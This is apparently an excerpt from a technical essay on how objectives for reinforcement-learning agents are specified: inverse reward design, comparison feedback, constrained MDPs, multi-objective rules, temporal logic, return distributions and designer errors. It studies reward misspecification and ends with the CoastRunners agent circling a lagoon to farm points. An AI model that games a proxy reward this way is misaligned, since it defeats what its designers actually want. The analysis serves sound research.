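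The training environment has no lava, so a robot there crosses none, whatever reward Alice writes. Her reward therefore provides no evidence about lava, and the robot stays as uncertain about it as it was at the start. Suppose it considers weights of −10, 0 and 10 per lava cell equally likely, and a shortcut across three lava cells would save 4 points of travel. A robot that takes the reward literally expects to gain 4 points from the shortcut, and so does one that averages over the three weights. One that plans for the worst case expects to lose 26, so it goes around. Avoiding the lava therefore requires both uncertainty about the weight and cautious planning, but the same caution would also keep the robot away from unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

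Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps that were 5 percent lava. Robots using inverse reward design and cautious planning entered the lava less often than robots that maximized the reward as written. This was true even when the robots had 50 numerical readings per cell instead of a lava detector. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as a target. A program supplied the flawed rewards, so the experiment does not test whether the assumption about designers fits real people.

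Lava suits the method because the candidate rewards include one that penalises it. If the candidates don't include the intended reward, P(w) is 0 for that reward, and no evidence can raise it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described by its colour values, where a weighted sum of those values probably cannot represent the true reward.

The two-action task has the same problem if the candidates are Markov rewards. Suppose Alice writes her usual proxy, which ranks policy 12 alone at the top. Every candidate that ranks 12 alone at the top also ranks policy 21 last. The better the robot thinks Alice is at designing rewards, the more certain it becomes that 21 is the worst policy, even though she would happily accept it.

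### Which mistakes does learning remove?

Learning from comparisons helps most when people can recognise good behaviour but cannot turn it into numbers. In Hungry Thirsty, for example, people could have compared complete runs by the number of steps without hunger. They would not have had to predict how ratings of single moments add up, and a reward model could have learned the equivalent of [0, 0, 1, 1] from their comparisons.

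Comparisons are less useful for setting the size of a rare penalty. Almost everyone prefers a parked car to a crashed one, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts practically the same answers whether the penalty for a crash is 50 or 1,000,000. For the reward model to learn the difference, people would have to compare risks, such as staying parked against driving with a one in 100,000 chance of a crash.

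People also cannot correct problems they cannot see. For example, a video of the care robot would not have shown how hard it was pressing on the patient's arm. Each choice between two options provides at most one bit of information, so learned rewards are subject to the same information bound as written ones.

Other kinds of feedback can fill some of these gaps. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers one reward from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops. In tests with simulated feedback, the combination did better than any single type. But each type needs its own assumption about people. For stops, *MAVRL* assumes that a person becomes more likely to intervene as the agent's mistakes accumulate. Someone who stops the agent because the phone rang would make harmless actions look bad. The inferred reward also depends only on the current state and action, so no amount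 or type of feedback would let it express the two-action task.

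## When is a different kind of objective needed?

Even with memory added to its state or a reward learned from people, an agent still maximises expected total reward. Some goals cannot be written as maximising an expected total, so no reward can express them, including one that depends on the entire past.

One case is the earlier goal of maximizing the lower of two expected returns. The designer would rather toss a coin once to choose between "always A" and "always B" than commit to either. But under any reward, the expected return of the toss is the average of the two options' expected returns, so it can't be higher than both. Her preference violates the independence axiom used by Bowling and colleagues.

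If she instead cared about the lower return within each run, a reward with memory would be enough. Skalse and Abate say the difficulty arises because the best action may depend on what the agent has already earned. This explanation fits the goal about single runs better than the goal about expected returns, because for expected returns some randomised policy without memory is always as good as any other policy.

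### Goals about what the agent could do

Basing the reward on the agent's whole history also fails when the goal is about what the agent could do. Suppose a robot walks into a room and stays there. In one building the door stays open, and in another it locks behind the robot. The robot never tries the door, so its history is the same in both buildings, and so is any reward based on that history. But if its instruction was "always be able to return to the start", it has obeyed only in the building where the door stays open.

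Skalse and Abate's modal rewards can express this instruction because they also depend on the environment's transition probabilities. For example, the agent could receive a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it cannot return to the start. To apply this rule, the agent or its designer needs a model of the building. Researchers have built algorithms for some modal tasks, including ones that limit side effects, but Skalse and Abate only outline a general method.

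### Limits on cost

A constrained MDP has one reward to maximise and one or more costs to keep within limits. If J(π) is the expected discounted reward of policy π, C(π) its expected discounted cost and d the limit, the problem is

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) gives the example of an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a budget. To use invented numbers, suppose each step of foraging brings 1 unit of food and 1 unit of risk, while hiding brings neither. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, an animal that always forages collects a discounted total of 10 units of each. If the limit on risk is 5, an animal that forages with probability one half at every step collects 5 units of each on average, which is the most food the limit allows.

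A designer might try to enforce the limit with a fixed penalty of λ per unit of risk. Each step of foraging then earns 1 − λ. If λ is below 1, the best policy is to forage all the time, which breaks the limit, and if λ is above 1, it is never to forage. At exactly 1, all policies tie. No value of λ makes foraging half the time the single best policy, because a reward minus a fixed multiple of a cost is another scalar reward, as *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes. The penalty of 2 in the cleaning gridworld was also a fixed penalty, although the method is described as "constrained" in the experiment's title.

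The usual alternative is to adjust λ during training. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current λ and updating λ. The updates tend to raise λ when the cost is over the limit and lower it when the cost is under. In the foraging example, λ would hover around 1. An agent that always switched to the best policy for the current λ would alternate between constant foraging and none, so its average cost over training could stay within the limit even if its final policy exceeded it.

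A designer can also penalize the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the limit. The resulting objective is no longer a scalar reward, because the expected cost is a property of the policy and not of any one run. According to *CSPO* (2026), such smooth penalties usually match the constraint exactly only as their coefficient ρ goes to infinity. With a squared penalty, for example, the best total for the foraging animal is 5 + 1/(2ρ), which is 5.5 for ρ = 1 and 5.05 for ρ = 10. But large coefficients make training noisier and can make the agent too cautious.

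Training can also respond abruptly to a fixed penalty. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) varied the weight on a penalty for entering lava from 0 to 1. With the penalty added directly to the reward, even a weight of 0.01 cut lava visits nearly to the minimum. The algorithm was partly responsible, since agents reached the goal more often when the reward and penalty were combined later in the calculation.

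A limit on expected cost does not protect every run. If one run in 100 has a cost of 100 and the others have none, the expected cost is only 1. Hamidi and Deacon base their argument on lethal limits, but an animal has to keep its temperature within bounds throughout its own life, not just on average over many possible lives. The more general problem in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* limits the expected value of a function of each run's total cost. If that function is 1 for runs over budget and 0 for the rest, the designer can cap the probability of going over. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026) includes a stricter option for heating and cooling a building. Before the system acts, it moves the agent's chosen action into the set that a model predicts will meet the requirement. An adjustable λ limits only the average violation,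 whereas this correction applies at every step, though it is only as reliable as the model.

### Several rewards and a rule for combining them

A constraint is one way to combine the expected totals of several rewards. More generally, a designer can choose k rewards and a function f, and score each policy by f(J₁, …, J_k), where J_i is the policy's expected total of reward i. Using the minimum as f expresses the coin-toss goal.

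If the rule f is smooth, Skalse and Abate suggest training the agent by following its slope. Suppose f multiplies two expected totals, which currently stand at 8 and 2. A small gain in the first total raises the product by 2 per unit, and a small gain in the second raises it by 8 per unit. The agent is in effect maximising a weighted sum that puts most of the weight on the reward with the lower total. The weights change as the totals change, which a single fixed reward cannot reproduce. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that fixed rewards fail for a broad class of goals that depend non-linearly on the distribution of states and actions, including constrained MDPs.

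Several rewards together can even express the task of using each of two actions once, as long as the agent does not randomise. Miura sets a minimum total for each reward and accepts the policies that meet every minimum. If we ignore discounting, one reward can give 1 for each use of action 2, with a minimum of 1, and another can give −1, with a minimum of −1. Policies 12 and 21 use action 2 once and meet both minimums. Policy 11 misses the first and policy 22 misses the second. Miura proves that such rewards and minimums exist for any lists of good and bad deterministic policies, provided no good policy has the same expected visits as a bad one. The designer never needs more rewards than there are bad policies.

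This approach cannot exclude some randomised policies. An agent that tosses a coin before each choice uses action 2 once on average, so it passes both tests, although it completes the task only half the time. Other rewards would not exclude it either, because its expected visits are the average of those of 12 and 21, so it meets any minimum that they both meet. Miura's general condition is that minimums can separate the good policies from the bad ones exactly when no bad policy's expected visits are a weighted average of the good policies' expected visits.

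Unlike this agent, one that tosses a coin only once, to choose between 12 and 21, always completes the task. But the two agents have the same expected visits, so they score the same under any rule for combining expected totals. A designer who cares about this difference needs an objective that depends on the order of events.

### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, describes entire runs. Its formulas combine statements about individual steps using "and", "or" and "not", and the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until". A policy's value is the probability that its run makes the formula true. The two-action task becomes "action 1 now and action 2 next, or action 2 now and action 1 next". The agent that tosses once has a value of 1, and the agent that tosses twice ½. LTL can also express repeated tasks, such as "always eventually return to the charger".

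But a formula is either true or false of a run, so LTL cannot express degrees of success. In a deterministic environment, every deterministic policy has a value of 0 or 1. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that no formula can then rank three such policies from best to worst. LTL also describes only what happens, so it cannot express the requirement that the agent be able to return. Skalse and Abate note that a related language, computation tree logic, can express many goals of that kind.

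Learning LTL goals is difficult even when the formula is right. Theorists often look for a guarantee that an agent will probably find a nearly optimal policy after a limited amount of experience, where the limit does not depend on the environment's unknown probabilities. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that such a guarantee is possible if and only if the formula covers a finite number of steps.

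For example, suppose the formula is "never fall" and the agent can patrol either of two routes forever. One route is safe, and the other has a one in a million chance of a fall at each step. After 1,000 steps on each, the agent will almost certainly have seen no falls, so it cannot tell which route is safe. Yet over an endless run, the probability of satisfying the formula is 1 on the safe route and 0 on the other. More data would reveal this particular risk, but a smaller one would still go unnoticed. If the formula covered only the first 1,000 steps, choosing the wrong route would lower that probability by about 0.001.

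Most algorithms translate the formula into an automaton, which tracks progress much as a reward machine does, and then reward the agent for reaching certain automaton states. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) treats many of these rewards as proxies. The rewards depend on extra settings, and a policy that maximises them is guaranteed to be optimal for the formula only in a limit that the settings can never reach. The designer may therefore state the task correctly and still train the agent on a different one.

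Shao's *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2025) adds that earlier algorithms with guarantees give little guidance on choosing these settings and need a lot of data. Shao's own algorithm needs less data and has a proof of optimality. This is consistent with the impossibility result, which rules out a limit on the data needed but still allows eventual success.

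### The whole distribution of returns

Another option is to keep one reward but stop judging policies by its mean. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, allow the objective to be a function of the entire distribution of returns. Their agent also sees its "stock" c, a running total that it updates after each reward r by

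c′ = (c + r)/γ.

Suppose the agent should collect exactly three apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and a running total of reward, called the stock, starts at −3. The objective is to end with the stock as close to 0 as possible, so the agent stops after the third apple. If the stock starts at −2, the same agent collects two. Ávila Pires and colleagues used this idea to train a single agent that could obtain various requested scores in the video game Pong. An ordinary reward that used the running total could also express the apple task, so the new objective is convenient here but not essential.

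An expected reward cannot express some distributional objectives. One is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the mean return over the worst runs, up to a chosen fraction of all runs. If that fraction is one half, a policy that always returns 5 has a CVaR of 5, and so does a policy that returns −15 in 10 percent of runs and 10 in the rest. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two policies returns −15 in 5 percent of runs, 5 in 50 percent and 10 in 45 percent, which gives a CVaR of only 3. Any expected reward that ranked the two policies equally would have to rank the mixture equally too.

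An agent can maximise CVaR with a method that Ávila Pires and colleagues adapted from earlier work. The method sets a target return, finds the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below it, and repeats this for other targets to find the best one. At the best target, an ordinary reward with a running total can identify an optimal policy, although no such reward reproduces the full CVaR ranking.

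These planning methods work only if a plan that is at least as good as another from every starting situation is also at least as good when the starting situation is random. The coin-toss goal does not meet this condition. Suppose two starting situations are equally likely. One plan scores (1, 0) from both, and another scores (1, 0) from the first and (0, 1) from the second. From either situation, the lower score is 0 under both plans. With a random start, the lower expected score is 0 for the first plan and ½ for the second. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that when an objective does not meet the condition, choosing the best-looking action in each situation can lead to a suboptimal policy.

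An objective that only requires the total reward to pass a threshold can also lead an agent to wait forever and earn nothing. Suppose the total must be above 0 and the agent can either take a reward of 1 now or wait. Waiting one more step never rules out success, even with discounting, so at every step the planning method may treat waiting as just as good as taking the reward.

### Which objectives contain which?

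Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective. One contains another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Reward machines contain Markov rewards. Arbitrary rewards on whole runs contain both reward machines and LTL, and arbitrary rules for combining several expected totals contain all of these. Each form in the following table still misses some rankings:

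| Form of objective | A ranking it cannot express |
|---|---|
| Reward machine | Staying in a state forever is best, and every policy with any chance of leaving is equally bad |
| LTL | Three deterministic policies in strict order, in a deterministic environment |
| Average reward per step over an endless run | One policy above another that differs only early in the run |
| Any reward on whole runs | Producing a certain run at least half the time is good enough, and a higher probability is no better |
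| Any rule that turns several expected totals into one number | One total has strict priority over another, in some environments |

The comparison covers only policies that depend on the current state. If policies can also use memory, part of the order no longer holds, because a reward on whole runs can distinguish an agent that tosses a coin once from one that tosses it twice, while a rule for combining expected totals cannot.

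Some of the containments would also be very hard to use. To match every reward on whole runs, a rule for combining totals may need one reward for each combination of state, action and next state. With 20 states and three actions, that is 1,200 rewards. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive forms are impractical to optimise in general, but they did not study the trade-off between expressiveness and ease of optimisation. The results on LTL support their suspicion for one language. A table by Abel and Ho suggests that the difficulty varies. It lists constrained and risk-sensitive objectives as more expressive than Markov reward but still suited to dynamic programming, the step-by-step calculation behind many standard algorithms. It lists strict priorities as unsuited to dynamic programming.

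### Is a single reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence, such as perception and learning. They argue that a single number can represent weighted combinations of goals, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They see methods designed for multiple objectives or for risk as solutions to special cases, and prefer one general method.

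Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, dispute this and argue that general intelligence needs rewards with several parts, both to develop it and to align it with what people want. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a single reward might be enough to make an agent intelligent and still fail to express what its designer wants. Silver and colleagues are right that a single reward can express weighted combinations of goals, and also many attitudes to risk if the state includes a running total. But no single reward can express the goal of raising the lower of two expected scores.

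A defender of scalar reward could reply that this goal is unreasonable. Suppose two patients need the only dose of a drug. Many people would toss a coin, because this gives both patients a chance. But once the coin has landed, one patient has no chance, so an agent that re-evaluated its options would want to toss again and would never give anyone the drug. The designer therefore has to commit the agent to the result of the first toss, and someone who cares only about who is finally treated has no reason to toss. Subramani and colleagues leave open whether goals that violate the axioms of rational choice are reasonable. The coin toss seems defensible when fairness at the outset is part of the goal.

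Richer objectives may also be more practical. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) suggests that real problems are usually easiest to specify with several objectives. For example, a designer may know that a building must stay within a certain temperature range but not how much energy a degree of discomfort is worth.

### Mistakes in richer languages

Designers can also make mistakes when they specify a task in a richer language. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied how people understand LTL and found that they made the most errors when turning English into formulas, which is what a designer has to do. Researchers in fields such as robotics and formal methods made errors similar to those of learners.

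Small differences in wording can change what an LTL formula requires. "Always eventually at the charger" allows a robot to leave as long as it keeps coming back, while "eventually always at the charger" requires it to stay there from some point on. It is also easy to mistranslate "do not open the door before fetching the key" as "no door until key". That formula requires the robot to fetch the key at some point, because "until" in LTL means that the second event must happen. A robot that touches neither the key nor the door would obey the English sentence but violate the formula.

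Experts can also make mistakes when they translate a formula into a reward. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* describes a 2014 method that rewarded agents using automata built from LTL formulas. Five years later, other researchers found counterexamples in which the translation was wrong.

Adding a constraint does not fix a mistake in the main reward. If the designers of the CoastRunners agent had limited its collisions but still rewarded it with the game's points, it could have kept circling the lagoon as long as it avoided the other boats.
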